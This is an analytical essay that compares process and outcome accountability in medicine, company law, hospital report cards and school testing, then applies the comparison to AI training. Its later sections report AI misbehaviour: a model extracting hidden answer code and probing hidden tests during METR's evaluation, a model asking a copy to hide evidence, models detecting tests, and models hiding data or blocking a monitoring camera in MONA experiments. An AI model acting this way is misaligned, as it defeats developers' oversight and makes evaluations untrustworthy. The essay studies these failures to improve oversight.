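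Common practice still counts as evidence, but jurors may find that it isn't good enough. Periop Leader (2025), a trade publication, describes a physician who followed evidence-based guidelines and was sued after another physician found that the patient had advanced prostate cancer. The patient won, partly because the trial made the guidelines look inferior to common practice. The new standard should make such verdicts less likely. But each state decides whether to adopt it, and *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) warns physicians that many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice for now.

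Peters advised the people who drafted the new standard, so he is not a neutral judge of it. But his criticism of custom is persuasive, because custom has the same weakness as any other fixed procedure.

### What happens when the legal standard changes

Some American states have judged physicians against others in their own area, and some against physicians nationwide. Many states switched from local to national standards at different times, which let Michael Frakes, an economist and law professor, study whether physicians respond to the standard itself.

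Frakes found in a 2013 paper that after states switched from local to national standards of care, the gap between a state's use of various treatments and the national average shrank by 30 to 50 per cent. For example, if a state performed Caesarean sections in 18 per cent of births and the national figure was 24 per cent, the 6-point gap would shrink to between 3 and 4.2 points. In *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (2015), he reports that local surgery rates also moved towards national rates, especially in rural counties.

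Doing what other physicians do is not necessarily good for patients, so Frakes and Anupam Jena studied the quality of care. They used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 to measure deaths, avoidable hospital stays and injuries during childbirth, and surveys to measure cancer screening. According to NBER's *Medical Malpractice Laws and Health Care Quality* (2014), a summary of their working paper, all of these measures improved in states that started with low quality and adopted national standards, while states that started with high quality showed no change.

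Some low-scoring states had probably just had a few bad years and might have improved anyway. But by the same reasoning, high-scoring states should have got worse, and they did not. The published version, *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, also found no evidence that treatment got worse where a new standard arguably tolerated lower quality.

Limits on the damages that patients could win had no substantial effect on the quality of care. Changing what physicians were supposed to do therefore seems to have mattered more than changing how much a bad result could cost. But physicians usually have insurance that pays the damages, so this is weak evidence about people who would have to pay for bad results themselves.

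National standards can also slow innovation. Healthcare Economist's *How does the legal system impact physician adoption of new medical innovations?* (2026) describes a study by Mushinski and Zahran. They used birth records from 1990 to 2002 to examine how often women who had previously had a Caesarean section gave birth vaginally as official advice on the practice changed. Physicians under national standards were slower to adopt innovations that were not yet standard practice, but quicker to adopt them once they were.

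This is sensible for a physician who wants to avoid a lawsuit. It helps patients if the profession adopts good ideas and rejects bad ones, but a national standard can spread a mistake as quickly as a good idea.

### Company directors and the business judgment rule

American courts give company directors even more protection. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder disproves this, the court usually will not ask whether the decision was wise. The Delaware Supreme Court, whose rulings govern many large American companies, said in 2000 that directors owe "process due care only".

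One reason is that shareholders want directors to take sensible risks. Suppose a new product has a one-in-four chance of earning $100 million and otherwise loses $10 million. On average it earns $17.5 million. If directors had to repay losses themselves, they would probably choose a safe project that earned $5 million, even though a shareholder with money in 50 companies would much prefer the risky one. Judges also know that a failed decision looks more foolish afterwards than it did at the time.

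Two Delaware cases show how much directors' liability depends on process. In 1985, the court held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without studying the terms or finding out what the company was worth. The price was nearly 50 per cent above the market price, so the result looked good. In 2006, the court cleared Disney's directors in a case over the roughly $130 million paid to a president who left after 14 months. Their process fell well short of best practice, but the court did not find it bad enough to hold them liable.

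After the Trans Union case, Delaware allowed companies to excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Boards also began to rely more on written opinions from investment banks that a price was fair. Such an opinion can improve a decision, but a board that buys one after making up its mind is complying only cosmetically.

Physicians have to show more than corporate directors do to defend their decisions, because other physicians can describe what competent treatment of a condition such as a heart attack looks like. No comparable standard exists for deciding whether to launch a new product, so under the business judgment rule, courts check only that directors were informed and honest.

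### Structure, process and outcome

Hospitals need to measure quality even when no patient sues. *The year of transparency* describes how, in 1966, the physician Avedis Donabedian divided measures of quality into structure, process and outcome. Structure is what a hospital has to work with, process is what its staff do for patients, and outcome is what happens to the patients. For heart attacks, a reviewer could check whether the hospital has a cardiologist on duty, whether patients receive aspirin, and how many are alive after 30 days.

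Structure is easy to check but furthest from what patients care about, because a hospital can use excellent equipment badly. Licensing a physician mostly checks structure too, since a medical degree shows what she was once able to do.

Process measures have several advantages over outcomes, according to *Composite measures of quality of health care*. They show staff what to change, depend less on how ill the patients were, and are available sooner when an outcome, such as the return of a cancer, takes years. They are faster even for heart attacks, where patients may die within days, because a hospital needs many deaths before it can distinguish poor care from bad luck.

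### How many patients it takes to compare two hospitals

Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, calculated how many patients would be needed to detect a difference in the quality of hospital care. They considered four kinds of drug that trials had shown to save lives after a heart attack, including aspirin and drugs that dissolve clots. They assumed that 30 per cent of patients would die without the drugs and 14 per cent would die with the best use of them.

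They then imagined two hospitals that each treat 450 heart attacks a year and have the same kinds of patients. One never uses the drugs, and the other uses them to some extent. The table shows how much data a reviewer would need from each hospital to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

| Use of the drugs at the better hospital | Deaths there | Data needed if comparing deaths | Data needed if comparing treatment |
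|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 21% | 1 year (450 patients) | Under two weeks (12 patients) |
| 31% | 25% | 3 years (1,350 patients) | About three weeks (27 patients) |
| 6% | 29% | 73 years | 4 months |

Deaths are much less informative because the drugs save only some of the people who receive them. In the second row, the hospitals' treatment rates differ by 31 percentage points, but their death rates differ by only 5. Other things being equal, detecting a difference one-sixth as large takes about 36 times as many patients.

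Real hospitals would be even harder to compare by deaths, because their patients differ. Mant and Hicks also chose assumptions that exaggerated how many lives the drugs would save. In the trials of aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs, only 11 per cent of untreated patients died, and at that rate perfect treatment would reduce the death rate by about 5 percentage points instead of 16.

But their calculation covers only treatments that trials have already shown to work. As they point out, survival also depends partly on the skill of the team that treats cardiac arrests. A reviewer who counted only prescriptions would miss that skill, while death rates would eventually reflect it.

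### Process scores and survival

In 2004, nearly all American hospitals began reporting how often they gave recommended care for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. In *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates*, Werner and Bradlow (2006) compared ten of these process measures with death rates at 3,657 hospitals, after adjusting for differences between patients.

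The measures predicted very little of the difference in death rates between hospitals. For heart attacks, hospitals at the 75th percentile of process scores had a death rate only 0.6 percentage points lower than hospitals at the 25th percentile after 30 days, and 1.2 points lower after a year. The differences for pneumonia and heart failure were smaller. Bradley, Herrin and colleagues (2006), in *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction*, studied 962 hospitals and found that process measures together explained only 6 per cent of the variation between hospitals in 30-day death rates after heart attacks.

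These findings are compatible with those of Mant and Hicks, who compared hospitals that used the drugs with one that never did. If two hospitals give the drugs to 90 and 96 per cent of patients, their death rates should differ by only about 1 percentage point, even on Mant and Hicks's generous assumptions. A process measure can be accurate and still be a poor guide to survival if nearly everyone already follows the process.

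*Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care* (Werner, Bradlow and Asch, 2008) reports that, for most heart attack measures, the small difference in deaths was still about three times what clinical trials of the treatments would predict. Hospitals that reliably give aspirin probably do other things well too. This makes the score useful for choosing a hospital, but paying hospitals to raise it may save fewer lives than the difference suggests, because patients at a hospital that improves only its aspirin rate will gain only the benefit of aspirin.

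Death rates are not a clear guide to good care either. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?* reviewed 36 studies and found that researchers using the same approach had reached opposite conclusions. Bradley and colleagues recommend measuring several processes together with outcomes.

### Publishing surgeons' death rates

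In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. New York state researchers reported that the state's adjusted death rate fell by 41 per cent between 1989 and 1992.

But a surgeon can also improve her record by choosing healthier patients. Suppose she operates on 80 ordinary patients with a 2 per cent risk of dying and 20 frail ones with a 10 per cent risk. She should expect 3.6 deaths. If the state's formula uses a risk of only 6 per cent for frail patients, it will predict 2.8 deaths, and she will look 29 per cent worse than she is. If she turns the frail patients away, her expected deaths will match the formula's prediction.

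David Dranove and three other economists tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They compared all elderly heart attack patients in the two states with those in the rest of the country. They included patients who didn't have surgery because a surgeon can't improve the whole group's results by refusing to operate on some of them. After the report cards came out, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before, relative to heart attack patients in general. Sicker patients had worse outcomes, and the cost of care rose. The economists concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

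In contrast, a 1998 study by Eric Peterson and colleagues found that deaths after bypass surgery fell faster among elderly patients in New York than nationally, with no sign that surgeons were turning patients away. But the study by Dranove and his co-authors is better suited to detecting harm to patients who never had the operation. The Dranove team's data ended in 1994, so their findings may not apply to later report cards with better adjustments.

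### How Medicare pays hospitals now

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, now combines the two approaches when judging hospitals. Its Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program holds back 2 per cent of certain payments and returns the money to hospitals according to their scores. For the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, clinical outcomes such as deaths within 30 days make up a quarter of the score. Safety, patients' experience and spending each make up another quarter.

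Medicare had gradually dropped most of the programme's early process measures, but in 2026 it added one for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals earn points for completing a set of steps on time, including blood tests and antibiotics. Physicians still disagree about whether requiring the whole set saves lives, so this measure could have the same problem that Werner and Bradlow found.

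Andrew Ryan and colleagues (2017) compared hospitals in the programme with small rural hospitals outside it over the programme's first four years. They found no improvement in processes or patients' experience, and no significant reduction in two of the three death rates they studied. A payment of at most a few per cent may be too small to change much.

### Testing schools

Schools have faced stronger pressure over results. In 1996, Chicago began to put schools with low reading scores on probation and to hold back pupils who failed tests. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for teachers who had changed their pupils' answers. They searched for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose pupils gave suspiciously similar strings of answers.

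They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary school classrooms each year, and that it became more common when incentives grew stronger. Chicago then retested more than 100 classrooms under supervision. Scores dropped sharply in the suspected classes but held up in classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers. Some teachers had therefore made real improvements under the same system.

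Schools can game tests in subtler ways than cheating. Jacob also found that Chicago's schools placed more pupils in special education and shifted attention from science and social studies to the tested subjects, as the theory of jobs with several tasks predicts.

To find real gains, researchers need a test that teachers have no reason to game. Dee and Jacob (2011) used a national test with no consequences for schools to compare states that first adopted school accountability because of the No Child Left Behind Act with states that already had it. By 2007, the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, but they found no gain in fourth-grade reading.

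David Deming and colleagues (2016) followed pupils from Texas high schools in the 1990s into adulthood. When a school risked the lowest rating, its pupils later completed more college and earned more at age 25, but when a school was close to earning a higher rating, its low-scoring pupils did worse in later life. Schools in the second group seem to have improved their ratings partly by moving weak pupils into special education, where their scores did not count. Pressure over results therefore helped when teaching weak pupils was the easiest way to get a better rating, and hurt when excluding them was easier.

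### Trust, politics and the choice of standard

People often choose between process and outcome accountability without such evidence. In *Accountability and Ideology* (2013), Tetlock, Vieider and colleagues studied how managers make this choice. According to Big Think, 75 business students and executives in the first of the two studies rated themselves on a scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, then chose between the two forms of accountability in three cases.

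| Case | Process option | Outcome option | Who leaned towards outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of an unspecified company | Judge how they work | Judge what they achieve | Conservatives |
| Public school teachers | Experts rate their teaching | Pupils' test scores | Conservatives, more strongly |
| Corporate managers who hire staff | Training and checks on hiring decisions | Share of African-American employees | Liberals |

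The third case reversed the usual pattern. One liberal wanted firm numbers for corporate diversity and didn't trust executives to mean what they said, while another thought teachers were professionals who should evaluate one another. Conservatives wanted to pressure teachers but thought it unfair to hold individual companies responsible for society's failures.

Distrust is one explanation. Another is that people care most about results when a value they hold strongly is at stake. For conservatives that value was efficient schools, and for liberals it was racial equality. The reversal fits both explanations, since each side may have distrusted the people it thought were failing to uphold its value.

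Managers also generally preferred to adjust the system they had chosen, rather than switch to the other one, when they learned that employees had cheated it.

The participants had to state their politics before they saw the cases, which may have made them answer more ideologically than usual. But in the second study, liberals and conservatives largely agreed when managers had clear evidence about how trustworthy employees were and how closely effort was linked to success. The cases in that study were not politically controversial, so the study doesn't show that such evidence would settle an argument about teachers.

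## Which incentive arguments carry over to training AI

AI developers also choose whether to judge a model by its methods or by its results. Outcome supervision means training the model on judgments of its final result, such as whether its program passes a set of tests. Process supervision means training it on judgments of its steps, such as whether each line of a proof follows from the one before. If the model assesses loan applications, developers could score it on whether borrowers repay or on whether it counted their debts correctly.

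Early experiments used mathematics problems. Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that models got about the same share of answers right whether feedback was based on their steps or their final answers. But keeping mistakes out of the reasoning required judgments of steps, or a checker that imitated those judgments. Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that a checker trained on judgments of steps was better at picking out correct solutions to harder problems than one trained on final answers. Both studies used models now long out of date.

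Leading laboratories now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. The scores come from automatic checks, such as hidden tests, and from other language models, called graders, that read a record of the attempt. This is mostly outcome supervision, though a grader can also lower the score for something the model did along the way. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported in 2025 that it had tried scoring steps for its R1 model and given up, partly because steps are hard to define and a model trained to score them is easy to game.

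Several researchers have compared this choice with the one human institutions face. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, liken a model's reward to an employment contract, which can never cover every situation. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A human worker will walk around the vase even if her contract doesn't mention it, because law and custom fill the gaps.

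Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argue for process supervision in a 2022 essay for their research organisation, Ought. They point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, without having watched similar telescopes succeed. They favour training AI on its process because developers can judge steps even when results arrive decades later or never, and because a model can't game a measure of results if developers don't use one.

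### Expecting judgment and being changed by it

Accountability changes people's behaviour largely because they expect to be judged. A loan officer may start verifying incomes as soon as she hears that her manager will check. Training can change a model's behaviour even if the model has no information about being judged, because it adjusts the numbers inside the model to make behaviour that scored well more likely.

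Suppose a model cheats in 1 per cent of its attempts, cheating scores better than honest work, and each round of training multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.5. After 12 rounds, the model will cheat in 57 per cent of its attempts, regardless of any expectations it has. But a person may correct a fault nobody has seen because she worries that somebody will notice it, while training can't penalise a fault that never appears during training.

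This difference removes one of the main arguments for judging process, that punishing people for bad luck is unfair and makes them bear a risk they dislike. The bank in the pay model had to pay more when results were noisy, but a developer doesn't have to pay an AI model more when its scores are noisy, so only the arguments about information remain.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, uses much the same definition of accountability as Bovens and concludes that people too often can't question the AI systems that affect them, discuss their answers or sanction them. In his account, the forum can instead question a responsible party, such as the developer, and the sanction should lead to changes in the AI. He treats the sanction and the change as separate stages. That separation is useful here because the threat of a fine influences a company only if the company expects to be fined, whereas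 retraining changes a model without relying on expectation.

In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask what a software agent would need in order to give an account of itself. It would have to plan for the possibility that someone might question its actions, and decide which records to keep. They expect a rational agent to put more effort into tasks it must answer for. They also expect it to avoid the side effects that accountability has on people, such as excessive caution, unless its designers build human biases into it. That is plausible for a program that calculates the loss from each sanction, but less so for language models, which learn from human writing.

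Their imagined example shows that questioning can help without any expectation of being questioned. After an earthquake, a robot delivers supplies late because of an obstacle missing from its map. The human operator questions the robot and learns that its rules let it request a new map only when its current one is at least a day old, so he cuts the limit to an hour. The robot improves because the operator found and changed the bad rule.

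Training can, however, produce something that resembles expectation. OpenAI has published the reasoning of a model that had been told not to use code for its calculations. The model considered whether a monitor would see the code and then decided to follow the instruction. A model that reasons this way might behave differently when it finds no sign of a monitor, though the reasoning doesn't show that it fears a penalty as an employee might.

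### Luck, and checkers that repeat a mistake

Luck matters much less in training than in judging a loan officer by one default, because developers can score a model on a huge number of attempts. If a method works 60 per cent of the time, its measured success rate will typically be off by about 15 percentage points over 10 attempts and by half a point over 10,000.

A checker's random mistakes average out too. If it reverses one verdict in ten at random, a method that is right 60 per cent of the time will score 58 per cent and one that is right half the time will score 50 per cent, so the better method still scores higher. But some checkers pass the same kind of wrong work every time. A program that just prints the answers a test expects will score 100 per cent whether it is tested 10 times or 10 million, and more training on that test will strengthen the model's habit of writing such programs.

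Luck also remains a problem when attempts are few. Ought cites government policy, long-range forecasting and institutional planning, where collecting results is expensive or impossible. A government cannot repeat a pension reform 10,000 times to average out luck, for example. In such work, the argument for judging people by their process applies to AI almost unchanged.

### When judging steps adds information

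The informativeness principle, that a measure is worth using if it adds information, carries over to training AI because it doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the measures.

A model that writes ten-step proofs might have a 5 per cent chance of getting each step wrong, independently of the others. If the answer is right only when every step is right, about 40 per cent of the answers will be wrong. Learning that an answer is wrong raises the chance that any particular step is faulty from 5 to only about 12 per cent, which provides little information about which steps to correct in training.

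Now the developer adds a judge that classifies nine steps in ten correctly. If she uses the judge alone, only 32 per cent of the steps it flags are wrong, because correct steps far outnumber wrong ones and it misjudges some of them. The figure rises to 56 per cent if she looks only at proofs with wrong answers, and she can ignore the flags on the rest. The judge's flags and the final answers are more useful together, as output and file scores were in setting the loan officer's pay.

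Faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer, and only judging the steps can catch it when it does. But judging the steps helps only as far as the judge can recognise good work, which people mostly learn to do from results. The telescope's engineers could trust its parts partly because they had tested them on the ground. A model that learned to judge steps from human ratings may reward steps that merely look careful, just as readers in the forecasting tournament were most often persuaded by the group with the least accurate forecasts.

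Ought expects most systems to combine the two kinds of supervision. An AI business adviser, for example, could consider only actions a human supervisor would approve in advance, then use a prediction of long-term results to choose among those that look equally good. This limits the harm a faulty prediction can do, because the adviser never chooses an action the supervisor would have rejected.

### How training finds loopholes

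Teachers and surgeons have found ways to improve their scores without improving their work. A model in training is more likely to find such loopholes because it makes far more attempts. Suppose each attempt at a task carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding a particular loophole. An employee who does the task 200 times has about a 2 per cent chance of finding it, while a model that makes 100,000 attempts is almost certain to. Training then makes the model more likely to use the loophole again.

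An employee who finds the loophole may leave it alone out of conscience or fear for her job. The robot that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe had nothing comparable to restrain it. Current language models have at least learned from a lot of writing about right and wrong, but they can still break rules they describe correctly.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others its submissions included code designed to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

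| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Changing the scoring rule raised the estimate more than twentyfold. METR considers none of the figures a robust measure of the model's ability. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

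The evaluation shows how much a checker can overrate a model by looking only at results, though not which behaviour OpenAI had rewarded in training. A developer who trained a model with the scoring rule in the last row would reward it for cheating.

Watching a model's conduct does not fully solve the problem. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a deceptive model to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers his tracks. He looks as lawful as an honest trader and makes more money, so supervisors who reward what they can see will prefer him, whether they check his profits or his paperwork.

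### Rewarding a step by what an overseer foresees

Farquhar and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, tested a method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) that closes off some of these loopholes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for the rewards that follow it, including any that it made easier to win by a trick. Under MONA, a step gets credit only for its immediate reward and an overseer's rating of how useful it looks for the rest of the task, regardless of what rewards actually follow.

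In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned a reward if it passed. Suppose its programs would pass strict tests 60 per cent of the time and weak tests 95 per cent. Ordinary training would favour weak tests because they lead to more reward later. Under MONA, the overseer would rate the weak tests poorly when the model wrote them, and the program's later success would not make up for that.

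Another experiment used loan applications. The model had to summarise each application without revealing a personal detail that should not affect the decision, then decide on the basis of the summary. Decisions that used the detail still scored higher, and under ordinary training the model learned to pass it on in hidden form. In the last experiment, a simulated robot was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera monitored it. Under ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in more boxes. MONA prevented such behaviour in all three experiments.

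This is close to having a manager rate a loan officer's file before he learns whether the borrower repaid, and MONA can fail in similar ways. An overseer who can't recognise a good but unfamiliar step will discourage it, so the model may be less capable than one trained on results. If she adjusts her ratings after seeing which steps led to high scores, she may bring the trick back. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The experiments are good evidence that the method can work, but they were small, with only two steps in the language-model tasks, so they are weak evidence about a model that works alone for days.

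### Why a clean test record reveals little

The argument about rare disasters also carries over, but a developer has the advantage of being able to run a model 10,000 times before anyone relies on it. A nuclear regulator can't test a reactor for meltdowns that way. If the model passes all 10,000 tests, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 cases like those tested.

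That may still be too many. A model that fails once in 100,000 tasks will probably pass all her tests, but if customers give it 10 million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times daily. Its copies may also fail together because they all have the same flaw, unlike the industrial plants in the earlier calculation.

Clean tests are also poor evidence if they differ from real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that a limited group of staff used internally. They saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests from those incidents and reports that improving the model's performance on them made it behave more safely in real use. So the developers still needed some bad results to learn what to test for.

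A model may also detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's software detected when a car was on rollers. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation it was in. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend tracking and setting limits on how often models detect tests, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

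Many current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend against showing this text to automated graders, because penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can hide a fault instead of removing it. A supporter of process accountability might expect the opposite advice, that developers should grade the reasoning.

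The guidelines do let graders penalise a model for trying to hack its test environment. Developers can therefore score a model's actions as well as its results, while leaving its reasoning unscored for monitors to read. A bank can't easily make this separation, because a loan officer who knows that her manager reads her notes may write them with him in mind, even if they never affect her pay. A developer can read a model's reasoning without training on it, though this works less well if the model has learned to consider who might be reading.

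Laboratories have sometimes exposed a model's reasoning to graders by accident. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* examines OpenAI training runs in which some graders had access to the reasoning. OpenAI found no clear harm and kept its policy against grading it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar error at Anthropic that exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward calculation. The failure to find clear harm in OpenAI's runs is only weak evidence that deliberate grading would be safe.

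METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so visible, and partly credits OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought. METR might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

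OpenAI has since put more weight on documenting its own methods. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It treats full safety cases, like those for oil platforms, as a long-term aim. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It also measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

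These rules make the developer accountable for its process, and people at a company respond to the expectation of being judged. But the rules can also produce impressive documents that nobody uses, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft, so outside checks matter. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16, and argues that the arrangement falls short of an earlier promise of employee-level access. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions even if they are unfavourable, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential supporting evidence.

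## Which findings about justification carry over to AI reasoning

Arguments about luck and information apply to any learner, but the psychological findings depend on how people think. A loan officer who has to explain herself looks for reasons she can state, worries about her manager's opinion and wants to seem consistent. Only experiments can show whether anything similar happens in language models, or in the people and programs that grade them, and researchers have tested only some of the findings this way.

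### Reasoning in words where it harms people

Chain of thought is the closest a model comes to explaining its reasoning. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether writing out reasoning makes models do worse on six tasks where people do worse if they put their thoughts into words. The table gives the results for two models, both now long out of date.

| Task | GPT-4o, direct answer | GPT-4o, chain of thought | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chain of thought |
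|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise letter strings that follow a hidden pattern | 87.5% | 64.4% | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Match a face to another picture of the same person | 64.0% | 51.2% | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Learn labels that break a simple rule | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds | 2.3 rounds | 6.4 rounds |
| Spot a logical contradiction | 53.2% | 93.9% | 65.2% | 67.5% |
| Judge water levels in tilted cups | 38% | 40% | 42% | 38% |
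| Choose the best of four similar flats | 47% | 45% | 50% | 62% |

Chain of thought hurt performance most in the first three tasks. The largest drop Liu and colleagues report, 36 percentage points on the letter strings, is less reliable than the figures in the table because it compares two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview always reasons before answering, while GPT-4o answered directly, but the models may also differ in other ways.

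The task with labels is the most relevant to accountability. GPT-4o had to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess, for up to 15 rounds. One feature predicted the group for eight of the ten vehicles, while the licence plates identified every vehicle. Without chain of thought, the model sorted all ten correctly by the second or third round. With chain of thought, it still got only about eight right after 15 rounds, apparently because it kept returning to the one-feature rule in its reasoning.

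De Langhe expected process accountability to push people towards rules in much the same way. But when the instructions told models to match licence plates, they learned as quickly with chain of thought as without it. The harm therefore came from what the reasoning focused on, and better instructions could remove that harm.

Liu and colleagues think that in the other three tasks, models lack some human limitations or abilities. For example, people forget most of what they read about four flats, while a model can go back to every detail. The researchers conclude that human failures help predict where chain of thought may fail. They compared their 50 results with random samples from 378 earlier comparisons, and none of 100,000 samples showed as large an average drop. That figure overstates the evidence, because the 50 results come from only six tasks.

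Nobody told these models they would have to answer to anyone, so the experiments test the effect of using words without accountability. The experiments also showed a harm that Hoffmann and colleagues looked for in people but did not find.

### Longer reasoning in newer models

Developers have since trained models to reason at much greater length. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extra thinking improved answers to questions about what a speaker meant but worsened answers to some questions about everyday physics and tricky wording, where the model's first answer was sometimes right.

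*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe or want. Long deliberation was associated with failure, and limiting its length helped. Models also often started from the answer options and looked for a way to justify one of them. Making the models reach their own answer before matching it to the options reduced this.

A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. One explanation is that errors accumulate. Suppose a model can solve a problem in 2 hard steps that are each 80 per cent likely to be right, 5 easier steps at 97 per cent each, or 20 steps at 98 per cent each. If every step has to be right, its chances of success are 64, 86 and 67 per cent.

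The difficulty of the questions may also explain part of the pattern. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding that wrong answers used 225 per cent more text than right ones, but hard questions would produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Experiments that limit the length of the reasoning are better evidence of whether length itself causes mistakes.

Reasoning can also strengthen a mistaken first guess. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a case where thinking led a model to search for confirmation of its initial assumption. Without thinking, it searched neutrally and found the answer at once. One case can't show how often this happens.

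These newer studies used different tasks from those of Liu and colleagues, so they don't show whether current models still do worse on letter strings or faces when they reason in words. They show that more reasoning is not always better, although the causes in models may have little to do with the causes in people.

### Judges who know the result

Researchers could easily test a model for outcome bias by asking it to rate the two versions of Baron and Hershey's bypass case. They could test moral luck with the story of the mother and the bath. Published experiments that do either are hard to find.

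*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that models disapproved more of other people's behaviour when they were also given unpleasant details with no bearing on the case. A patient's death might have a similar effect, but because it is a result of the decision, a model might treat it differently from an unrelated misfortune.

Models also may not assign blame as people do. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models largely agreed with people about whether patients were responsible for harmful behaviour, but were less likely to find them at fault. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that verdicts also depended on how the narrator told the story. Models blamed narrators more when they criticised themselves, and attempts at self-justification backfired.

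Developers have a more immediate reason to worry about graders that have the final answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a bias called fallacy oversight, in which a model acting as a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and considers only whether the result is right. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested six models for 12 judging biases, and the more advanced models were not always less prone to them.

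Suppose a model attempts 100 problems and gets 70 answers right, but 14 of those 70 solutions contain a false step. A judge that checks only the answers will pass all 70, so a fifth of the solutions it passes will contain a false step. A developer who uses this judge to grade steps is rewarding results, even if she thinks she is using process supervision.

When a judge can't follow some steps in an AI's reasoning, a right answer is fair evidence about those steps, just as repayment of a loan is fair evidence about what an incomplete loan file leaves out. But a step can be false even when the answer is right. Hiding the final answer might help the judge assess the steps, as hiding results helps human reviewers, unless the judge can work the answer out.

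Measuring the problem requires solutions in which experts have marked the mistakes. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides such solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban, but it concentrates on errors serious enough to produce a wrong conclusion. It can be used to test whether a judge finds the real mistake in a wrong solution. Testing for fallacy oversight requires solutions with right answers but false steps.

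### Convincing wrong answers

In the forecasting tournament, the least accurate group wrote the most persuasive justifications. Training a model on human approval might also produce persuasive justifications for inaccurate answers, if people approve of answers that merely sound right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) appeared to show that training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people prefer, usually with the help of a reward model that predicts their preferences. The training did not make the model better at its tasks. But when people had a few minutes to check each answer, the rate at which they approved wrong answers rose by 24 per cent on questions about long texts and by 18 per cent on programming.

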